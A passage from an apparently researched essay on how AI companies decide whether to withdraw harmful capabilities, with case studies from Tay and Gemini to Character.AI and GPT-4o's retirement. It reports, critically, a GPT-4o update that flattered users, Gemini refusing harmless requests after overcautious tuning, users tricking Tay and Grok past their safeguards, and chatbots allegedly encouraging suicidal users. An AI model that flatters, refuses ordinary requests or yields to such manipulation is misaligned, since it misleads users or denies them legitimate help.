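A single bad year can also produce Bowman's result. A company that earns 10% in each of five years has an average return of 10% and no variation. If it loses 15% in the last year instead, its average return falls to 5% and its returns vary much more, even if its managers took no extra risks. Henkel (2009), in *The Risk-Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, estimated that lopsided results like these account for most of the relationship.

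Chance alone can produce the pattern that Fiegenbaum and Thomas found. Suppose every company in an industry earns 10% a year in the long run, some steadily and others erratically. Over five years, the steady companies would all average close to 10%, while the erratic ones would often average well above or below it. Both the lowest and the highest returns would therefore belong to companies with variable profits. The industry's results would appear to confirm prospect theory even if no manager had reacted to a target.

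Greve avoided part of this problem by measuring performance first and managers' decisions afterwards. In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), he studied when American radio stations changed their format, which is risky because listeners may leave. The further a station's audience rose above its target, the less likely the station was to change. The size of a shortfall below the target made less difference. In *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations* (2003), he found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research and launched more innovations when their returns were below target.

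Greve's results are fairly good evidence that companies treat a target as a dividing line, but they are less clear about which companies would resist withdrawing a product. A company well above its target may see no reason to change anything, including a product that has started to cause harm. A company below its target looks for changes that will improve its results, as the radio stations hoped a new format would. Withdrawing a popular AI feature usually lowers sales at first, so a manager who is behind target may change almost everything else. She has a reason to drop the feature only if it is losing money or using chips that could earn more elsewhere, as Sora was.

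### Avoiding losses and dividend cuts

Companies also seem reluctant to report losses. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that surprisingly few American companies report a small loss and surprisingly many report a small profit. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit. If so, managers treat zero earnings as a reference point and take steps to reach it.

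Durtschi and Easton (2005) replied in *Earnings Management?* that the method may have created the gap. To compare large companies with small ones, researchers divide each company's earnings by its stock market value, and investors put a lower value on companies that lose money. A profit of five cents on a $10 share is 0.5% of the share price, but a loss of five cents on a $5 share is 1%. Dividing by the price therefore pushes small losses away from zero and leaves a gap there. When Durtschi and Easton looked at earnings per share without dividing by the price, they did not find the gap. Even if managers do avoid small losses, adjusting an accounting estimate is a much smaller step than leaving a harmful product on sale.

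A dividend cut is more like a withdrawal, because the company takes away something people have come to rely on. *Payout Policy in the 21st Century* (Brav, Graham and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed 23 others. More than 90% of survey respondents said they tried to avoid cutting the dividend, and about two-thirds said they would raise outside money before doing so. Some of the interviewees described selling assets, laying off staff or passing up profitable investments to protect the dividend. The executives clearly treated last year's dividend as a reference point.

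The executives may not have been biased, since most of them expected a dividend cut to have bad consequences, and a company's share price does tend to fall when it announces one. Michaely and Roberts (2012) found in *Corporate Dividend Policies* that privately held British companies keep their dividends less steady than listed companies do, which suggests that outside investors account for much of the reluctance to cut them. If products are like dividends in this respect, an AI company may find it harder to withdraw them once it has sold shares to the public, whatever its executives feel about losses.

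Guenzel's 2025 study of mergers is more convincing than the work on risk and return, though the effect it found was modest. Chance determined how much extra the buyers paid, so Ruefli's and Henkel's objections do not apply.

### Testing the effects on AI products

No published study appears to have tested any of these effects on decisions to withdraw an AI capability. An experiment could recruit people who make or advise on such decisions, including product managers, engineers and lawyers at AI companies. Each would read about the same feature, with the same future revenue, evidence of harm and relaunch cost, and choose whether to keep it.

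The researchers would vary three details that should not affect a calculating manager's decision: whether the forecast already included the feature's revenue, whether permission to sell it lapsed unless renewed, and whether participants had approved the launch in writing at an earlier session. If participants kept the feature equally often in every version, that would count against the psychological explanation. If they kept it more often only when they had approved the launch, escalation would be the likely cause.

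Participants would then decide again in committees of five. In some committees, all members would have read the same material, while in others each member would have read a different part. This would show whether discussion corrects a bias or enlarges it, but it would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 60% of people keeping the feature, researchers would need about 170 people in each of the two conditions being compared. The same test on committees would need about 170 committees, or 850 people, in each condition.

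Company records would be more realistic than a written case. Software companies usually log when they learned of a fault and when they removed the feature or rolled it back. A researcher could compare similar faults from early and late in a financial quarter. A day without the feature costs about the same at either time, but late in the quarter managers know whether it will make them miss a target. If they took longer to act when they were only just on course to meet it, the target probably influenced the delay. The researcher would have to leave out companies that restrict software changes at the end of a quarter, because that rule would also delay rollbacks.

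For now, the case for applying each effect to AI companies rests on the following evidence.

| Effect | Evidence in individuals | Evidence in organisations | What would have to be true in an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference points | Strong. Framing changes people's choices, and Boston sellers judged offers by what they had paid. | Moderate. Radio stations and shipbuilders responded to targets, and executives protect last year's dividend. The research on risk and return is unreliable. | The people with the most say compare withdrawal with current revenue, or with a forecast that includes it. |
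| Loss aversion | Good, though researchers dispute its size and cause. Practice removed the endowment effect in card dealers, but futures traders were more affected than students. | Weak. Investors' reactions could explain the reluctance to cut dividends, and the gap in reported earnings may come from the method. | Executives, or the people who judge them, give lost revenue more weight than an equal gain. |
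| Status quo bias | Good in questionnaires. Real choices, such as health plans, are harder to interpret. | Indirect. Majority voting could enlarge or reduce it, depending on how divided the members are. | Executives would keep a product that they would not choose afresh, even after allowing for the real costs of change. |
| Omission bias | Good in imagined cases such as vaccination. | None of these studies of companies separates it from status quo bias. | The product runs until someone stops it, and executives expect more blame for stopping it than for leaving it on. |
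| Escalation | Mixed. Later researchers only partly reproduced Staw's result, and sunk costs matter less in some experiments with real money. | Moderate. Venture capital firms and buyers of other companies persist too long, but the measured effect on buyers is small. | The people who approved the launch still decide, or past spending distorts the forecasts that others rely on. |

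## What AI firms have done with capabilities in use

The psychological, business and organisational explanations all depend on the assumption that AI firms are slow to withdraw what they sell. A sceptic can reply that they are often quick. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to find the cars and repair them one by one, whereas a firm that hosts its own model can switch off a feature for everyone within hours. Forristal reports that OpenAI soon brought back ChatGPT's old interface after users disliked a redesign released on 9 July 2026. OpenAI also closed Sora while hundreds of thousands of people were still using it. If firms withdraw a product whenever its faults are serious enough, there is no resistance to explain.

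The table lists ten cases in which a company removed or limited an AI capability after public complaints. It also shows the number of days from the first widely reported complaint about the fault to the company's main response.

| Capability | First public warning | Action | Days between | What the firm removed | Who pressed for it | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | 23 March 2016 | 24 March 2016 | 1 | The whole chatbot | Twitter users, journalists | Briefly, by accident |
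| Meta's science model Galactica | 15 November 2022 | 17 November 2022 | 2 | The public demonstration | Scientists on Twitter | No |
| Cruise's robotaxis | 2 October 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 24 | All driverless rides | California's vehicle regulator | Only tests with safety drivers |
| Google Gemini's images of people | About 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2024 | About 2 | Pictures of people | Users of X | Yes, from August 2024 |
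| Apple's news summaries | 13 December 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 34 | Summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps | The BBC, press organisations | Yes, later in 2025 |
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | About 26 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | About 2 | One update | Users | No |
| Meta's Instagram image feature | July 2026 | July 2026 | Under 7 | AI images based on public accounts | Users, privacy advocates | Meta left this open |
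| Amazon's face recognition for police | 22 May 2018 | 10 June 2020 | 750 | Use by police | Civil rights groups, researchers | Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Grok's sexualised images of real people | Late December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | About 14 to 20 | Some edits and images | Regulators, people in the pictures | The removal was only partial |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | 22 October 2024 | 29 October 2025 | 372 | One feature, for under-18s | Families, state authorities | Not before the firm's bankruptcy |

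The starting dates involve some judgement. Cruise's count begins with a crash that badly injured a pedestrian, but San Francisco officials had already complained about its cars for months. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of the cars collided with a fire engine. Counting from that request, Cruise took 69 days.

### The quick withdrawals

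Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from what people wrote to it, and Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate such attacks. Meta's language model Galactica wrote convincing scientific prose with invented facts and references. Its team said it had paused the demonstration, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people had been misusing it. Meta withdrew only the demonstration, which was the easiest way to use the model, and the weights stayed available to researchers.

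Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Second World War German soldiers of several ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it said had relied too much on users' short-term reactions. It first changed the model's standing instructions, then began the rollback a day later.

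A Meta feature let people ask for AI images inspired by anyone's public Instagram account. Gulf News reported that Meta told TechCrunch it had listened to users and wanted time to refine the feature before deciding whether to bring it back.

Apple and Cruise each took several weeks to suspend an AI capability in use. An iPhone summary of a BBC alert falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained publicly on 13 December. Apple seems to have tried the mildest correction first, promising on 6 January to label AI summaries more clearly. Ten days later it began switching the summaries off for news apps while it worked on improvements.

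Cruise halted its driverless service only after a regulator had stopped part of it. Another car had struck a pedestrian and thrown her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. Two days later Cruise halted driverless rides in other states, where it could still legally run them, saying that it needed to rebuild public trust.

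Most of the quick withdrawals cost the firm very little. Tay, Galactica and the Instagram feature were free and had only just appeared. OpenAI could replace the faulty version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, so its subscribers still had what they had been paying for a week before. These cases show that AI firms can act within days, but not whether they would do so at the expense of an established source of revenue.

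### Amazon's face recognition for police

Amazon's Rekognition compares a face with a collection of photographs and returns likely matches. On 22 May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, published documents about Rekognition's sale to police in Oregon and Florida and called on Amazon to stop selling it to them. Two months later the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

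Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted any match with at least 80% confidence, the default setting, while Amazon recommended 99% for police. A stricter setting does produce fewer false matches, but the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold. In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Rekognition misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time. Amazon replied that they had tested an old version, and a different function from the one that matches suspects. It also said it had received no report of police misusing the product, and it asked Congress for rules.

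Amazon banned police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for one year on 10 June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass a law. Organisations that search for trafficked and missing children could continue to use the software. In its announcement, Amazon did not concede that critics had been right about the software's errors.

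Lost sales can hardly explain the two years of delay, because Washington County had been paying Amazon only $6 to $12 a month. Amazon may have feared losing other government business, or it may have believed that its product was sound. The timing fits with firms waiting for one another to act. IBM said it was leaving general face recognition two days before Amazon announced its ban, and Microsoft announced limits on police sales the day after. Congress passed no law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban until further notice. If firms prefer existing arrangements, that preference would have favoured keeping the ban, because it was the existing arrangement by then.

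### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available within the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed or nearly undressed. On 9 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer create images of real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images where they were illegal.

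Branch, an advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen, sets out Musk's explanation in the essay *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok makes pictures only when users request them, and that the company fixes bugs immediately when someone tricks the model. Branch replies that a system whose safeguards are so easy to get around is not under control. He cites independent tests in which Grok's separate website and app still produced sexualised pictures after the limits on X took effect. He adds that over thirty organisations had warned the White House about Grok months earlier, and that in February 2025 Musk had invited users to post their most "unhinged" sexual material from Grok.

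Branch's essay is advocacy, since he wants the government to stop using Grok, but the sequence of limits is still informative. The first limit put a free feature behind a paywall, which protected people in the photographs only from abusers who were unwilling to pay or to be identified. The second came after regulators in several countries had intervened, on the day California's attorney general announced an investigation.

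Even two weeks of delay is hard to defend as prudent. Legitimate users would have lost very little if X had stopped Grok from altering strangers' photographs while engineers built a filter, and xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. Branch reports that US federal agencies kept using Grok in the meantime and that the Defense Department planned to bring it onto its networks.

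### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with personalities and talk to them for as long as they like. On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. More families sued. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said that her autistic son developed panic attacks and began harming himself within months of downloading the app, which was rated for ages 12 and over.

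Character.AI spent the first year on milder corrections. It directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, gave minors a more restricted model, reminded people how long they had been chatting, and offered parents reports on their children's use. Then on 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that until then they could chat for up to two hours a day. Minors could still use other features, which the Kentucky Attorney General objects to in a complaint, citing a new one called Stories.

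Character.AI presented the decision as a precedent for putting teenagers' safety first and said it was going further than its competitors, according to Fortune (2025). It also acknowledged questions from regulators and recent news reports. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of users, though that figure relied largely on the ages users had given.

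No court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, because the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled several of the cases in early 2026. While the cause was in dispute, trying a safer model and parental reports was a defensible first step. It is less clear why the company needed a year to conclude that these measures were not enough, and it has not published the evidence that changed its mind.

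Character.AI acted faster on a complaint from Disney, which sent it a letter in September 2025 demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. By the end of the year, the company had removed chatbots that imitated Elsa, Darth Vader and others. The families' claims were harder to prove than Disney's clear legal claim, and meeting them meant giving up a whole group of users rather than deleting a few characters.

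### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The published accounts give little support to the idea that turning customers away led to the filing, though executives elsewhere might take the bankruptcy as a warning against doing so.

Character.AI was already in difficulty before the age limit. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, apparently from the summer of 2025, puts its revenue at about $30 million a year and reports that the company expected to reach $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month, by December. *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai*, a French account of the court papers, reports that it took in $2.8 million in December 2025, the first full month without open-ended chat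 for minors. The age limit may explain some of the shortfall, or the forecast may have been too high.

By August 2026, Character.AI's monthly revenue had risen to $5.3 million, with a little under half coming from advertising. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month, which was more than it earned in its best month. The company had already almost halved its computing bill since late 2024 by moving to cheaper models, and *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that it made its product worse and still burned through cash. Court papers put its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

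Legal trouble contributed too. The new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company approached 28 possible partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. The Russian report *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026) adds that, according to the court papers, lawsuits and regulatory risk had deterred buyers and investors. Many of those lawsuits concerned conversations that took place before the age limit, so if they prevented a rescue, the lesson for other firms would be to act sooner.

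Character.ai kept its chatbots running during bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that all services would continue and that it would close the platform only if nobody made a suitable bid. On 2 December it announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer will not take over the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed a judge's approval.

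### Research on abandoned systems

Two groups of researchers have collected cases more systematically. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) consulted experts and searched news reports and government documents, and found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems were used for tasks such as flagging benefit fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk.

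Officials had stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use. Government reviews or legal challenges contributed to 18 of those 31 decisions, and critical press coverage to 17. Across all 61 cases, the most common factor was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which appeared in 31 cases. Several factors usually operated together, so the counts do not show which was decisive.

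Some government agencies kept using harmful systems for years. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press reports and lawsuits. Michigan used a faulty fraud detector for about two years. Neither government sold its system, so lost sales cannot explain the delays, although both may have valued the money they expected to recover. In Indiana, officials found that a system for administering benefits did not work as promised, but the supplier still expected the state to honour the contract. Contracts and routines can evidently delay withdrawal even when an agency has no sales to lose.

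Public bodies differ from AI companies in ways that limit the comparison. Someone who depends on benefits cannot move to another government, so an agency can ignore complaints for longer than most firms can. Agencies also answer to auditors and legislators with powers over them.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, both public and commercial, using timelines built from news reports, court papers and other public records. In 24 cases the system was no longer in use by the time of the study, and in the other 16 it was still running. Critics tended to discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner, who then decided what to do. These stages could overlap or repeat.

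Owners often denied the problem at first. The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a chatbot called Tessa, which gave a user harmful advice about eating. When the user posted about it on Instagram, a vice president of the association accused her of lying. After an outcry, the vice president withdrew the accusation and the association took Tessa down. An Oregon child welfare agency, by contrast, decided to drop a screening tool within two weeks of an Associated Press story, although it had used the tool for four years.

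Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were withdrawn within days with those that lasted months or years. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than systems that other processes depended on. When an American court ruled against an algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to train people quickly to do the assessments. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' worry that firms will hesitate to withdraw a model once it is part of other software, although the clearest examples come from government.

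Most owners who stopped using a system did so by choice. Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. Lawyers in one Idaho case spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state agreed to settle. The researchers found these patterns by comparing cases, without a statistical test. They suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts influenced some decisions for which owners gave other reasons.

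A withdrawal may also be less complete than it looks. Palo Alto and Los Angeles stopped using crime predictions from PredPol, but the company continued to sell them to dozens of other cities. Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if even one user gave it up, so their 24 abandonments include products that stayed on the market.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

Embarrassment helps to explain the fast withdrawals, but the amount of bad publicity does not fully explain them, since Amazon endured two years of it. A firm faces the most pressure when its own customers can see the fault. Anyone could reproduce the faults in Tay, Gemini and the GPT-4o update and post screenshots of them. By contrast, people whom the police misidentify may never learn that software was involved, and harm to a teenager in a private chat may come to light only after a death.

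Firms did not correct the most serious alleged harms fastest. Google took about two days to deal with Gemini's absurd historical pictures, while Character.AI took a year to end a feature that families blamed for their children's deaths. Some delay is reasonable in a case like Character.AI's, because linking a suicide to a chatbot requires evidence about a person's whole life, whereas nobody could dispute what Gemini had drawn. But the evidence against Grok was as plain as the evidence against Gemini, and X took at least a week longer to act than Google did.

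Firms generally acted faster when they had less revenue to lose, but not always. The fastest withdrawals involved almost no lost income, and Character.AI gave up paying customers only after a year. But Amazon took the longest to act on a product that earned a trivial amount from at least one police force, and Apple took a month to withdraw a feature that it did not charge for separately. A product's direct sales may be a poor measure of what executives believe they would lose. Apple had used AI features to advertise its new iPhones, and withdrawing one would have contradicted the advertising.

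Age is the factor most likely to mislead. The features withdrawn quickly were mostly days or weeks old, while those withdrawn most slowly had been available for years. This is partly because a firm that removes a feature on its third day cannot have waited longer than three days. The pattern still holds under a fairer comparison, which uses the feature's age when the first warning appeared. Rekognition had then been on sale for about 18 months, and Character.AI had been open to the public for about two years. An older product has more dependants, more revenue in the forecasts and more people who have staked their reputations on it. All three explanations therefore predict this pattern, and the table is no help in choosing between them.

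The effect of a legal threat depends on its form. A lawsuit for damages lets a firm keep a capability in use while the case proceeds, and may make the firm reluctant to admit a fault. A firm has much less room to delay when a regulator can suspend its permit, as Cruise found. Disney's letter worked quickly because the law supported Disney and the recipient lost little by complying.

### Capabilities that firms quietly keep

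Every case in the table became known because people complained loudly and the firm responded. A firm that finds a fault, discusses it and leaves the product alone usually publishes nothing. If no outsider notices the fault, the decision is never recorded in a database or reported in a newspaper. A table of withdrawals will therefore make firms look responsive, however often they decline to act.

The missing cases could also make the firms' record better than it looks. Engineers may repair or remove many faulty features before customers notice, and they have little reason to announce it. Suppose AI companies discover serious faults in 100 features, 20 of these cases become public, and the companies withdraw 15 of those 20 features within a month. The success rate in the public record is then 75%. The true rate would be 25% if the firms also withdrew 10 of the 80 features whose faults stayed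 secret, and 85% if they withdrew 70 of them, but the public record would be the same in both cases.

Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information for a timeline, so the 24 abandonments among their 40 cases do not mean that firms abandon 60% of harmful systems. Redden and colleagues counted only systems that someone had stopped, and they acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Both groups would also have found cases with press coverage more easily, so coverage may look more important than it is.

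Averaging only completed withdrawals also understates how long firms take to act. Suppose two features draw complaints in January, and the firm removes one after a week but still sells the other in December. The average is one week because it leaves out the second feature. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count each survivor's time so far and estimate the chance of dying in each period among those still at risk. Researchers could estimate the chance of withdrawal in each week after a warning in the same way, but only if they knew about the features that were still running.

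To settle whether AI firms resist withdrawal, researchers would need a list of serious faults chosen without regard to how the firms responded. For each fault, they would need the date an employee first reported it, the evidence and likely harm at that time, and the date and nature of every correction. They would also need the revenue at stake, the number of customers' products that relied on the capability, and the milder options that managers considered. Two independent experts, not told how long the firm took, could judge how soon a fair decision-maker would have acted. If firms consistently acted later than that, it would suggest resistance, and researchers could then check whether the delay grows with revenue, the product's age or the number of people who must approve a removal.

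Firms already hold much of this information in their fault logs, and the incident reports that California and the European Union require could supply some of it for the most serious events. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of the systems that governments use, and suggest asking how long a system stayed in place after people raised concerns. A register for commercial AI that answered this question would include the capabilities that firms kept in use. Until one exists, outsiders will mostly learn about such decisions through leaks and court cases, as they did when Frances Haugen's documents revealed Facebook's ranking formula.

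## When customers oppose the withdrawal

Most of the firms in the table of withdrawals faced critics who wanted a capability gone, but sometimes the loudest complaints come from customers who want to keep it. An executive who feels no attachment to a product may still leave it running because users regard it as theirs and threaten to cancel their subscriptions. The firm is then responding to its customers' loss aversion rather than its own.

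### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts its time as ChatGPT's default model at 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users with almost no notice. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o. Some people complained that GPT-5 was worse at creative work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

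OpenAI had criticised GPT-4o before bringing it back. In April 2025 it rolled back an update that made the model flatter users, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". On 26 August, after GPT-4o's return, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thinking. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides, and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Also in November, a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match what people should want from it.

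OpenAI did make a milder correction. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. The switching may have protected some of the people most at risk, but it angered users who had paid for a choice of models.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work. It said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits or give safety as a reason.

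Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

The protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had intended. Giving people time to move their work was a fair reason for some of that delay. It was a weaker reason to keep the model available for emotional conversations after the first lawsuit, unless the switching worked well, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether it did.

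### Replika's users lose their partners

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion. About half of its users treated the companion as a romantic partner, and paying subscribers could use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had returned sexual advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

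De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the change to study how people react to losing such a companion. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the number mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The mood of the forums had not worsened in the same weeks of 2022.

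Two surveys measured how attached users were to Replika. In the first, 101 users recruited from Reddit felt closer to it than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated how much they would mourn each on a scale of 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. People who join forums about an app are probably more devoted to it than its other users, so these averages are likely too high for Replika's customers as a whole.

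The mental health figures also need care, because they show that some people suffered but not how many. Only four posts mentioned mental health problems before the change. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects such as depression, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 of those blamed changes in Replika.

On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February restore their old companions, including erotic role-play. Newer users did not get this option. The chief executive said the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". The company thus treated earlier users as having a claim to the feature that newer users lacked, which is how people reason when they judge a change against what they already have.

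### Would the loss have faded?

Suppose a new model adds ability that users value at 10 and loses warmth that they value at 6. A newcomer who tries both models prefers the new one by 4. A user of the old model who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains counts the change as a net loss of 2 (10 minus 12) and objects. This is the endowment effect, and it should fade as she gets used to the new model. After some months she would refuse to go back, because she would then be losing the added ability. Another user may value the lost warmth at 15. He is worse off by 5 even without loss aversion, and getting used to the new model will not change that.

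OpenAI let subscribers keep choosing GPT-4o for another six months, which came close to testing whether customers get over losing a model. By the end, only 0.1% of users still chose it, so most users either got over the loss or never felt it. But that figure understates the remaining demand. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* notes that free users had lost GPT-4o in August, so most of the people counted could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Some people may also have given up on GPT-4o because ChatGPT kept switching them to other models.

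Online posts support both readings. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 posts over two of those days and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Both readings predict shock in the first days after a removal, and posts from those days cannot show whether it lasts.

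Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing else was an adequate substitute. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, six months after the first withdrawal, and then declined. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and has only partly checked the accuracy of the sorting.

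Protesters may have stopped posting after February because they had lost hope, even if the loss still hurt. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that people try to rescue a companion while they think the change is reversible and move towards acceptance when it seems final. The Replika posts stayed unusually negative for nearly a month, but the data end there, so they cannot show whether the distress lasted longer.

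It is also unclear what GPT-4o's successors lacked. Many users called them cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, disputes in its title that empathy was the difference. Users may instead have missed GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them, or the working habits they had built around it.

OpenAI could separate these explanations with a blind test. Long-standing GPT-4o users and newcomers would talk to GPT-4o and its replacement for a few weeks without knowing which was which. If both groups preferred GPT-4o, it would have a quality that the replacement lacks. If long-standing users preferred it only when they could see its name, they would be attached to the name and its history. If only long-standing users preferred it in the blind test, the likely cause would be habits that fit the old model, and they could form new ones in time.

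### What notice and choice achieved

The three changes differed in how much warning users got and what they could use instead.

| Change | Notice | Alternatives for users | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | None at first. From 24 March, earlier users could restore their companions. | Weeks in which negative posts outnumbered positive ones, with many mentions of refunds, then a partial reversal |
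| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Almost none | GPT-5 only, until GPT-4o returned for subscribers | Protest, then a reversal within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth. Some organisations kept GPT-4o until 3 April. | More posts than in August, but no reversal |

Users protested even when they had advance notice. The February retirement had the longest notice of the three and drew more #keep4o posts than the first removal. But by then the campaign was six months old, and the people still using GPT-4o were probably those who cared about it most. Notice also gives opponents time to organise. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures and that some users wrote to OpenAI's investors.

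Advance notice may still reduce people's suffering, even if they complain just as much. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study of people whose immersive interaction with an AI ended. Those who were warned felt less loss than those who weren't, especially if they were strongly attached.

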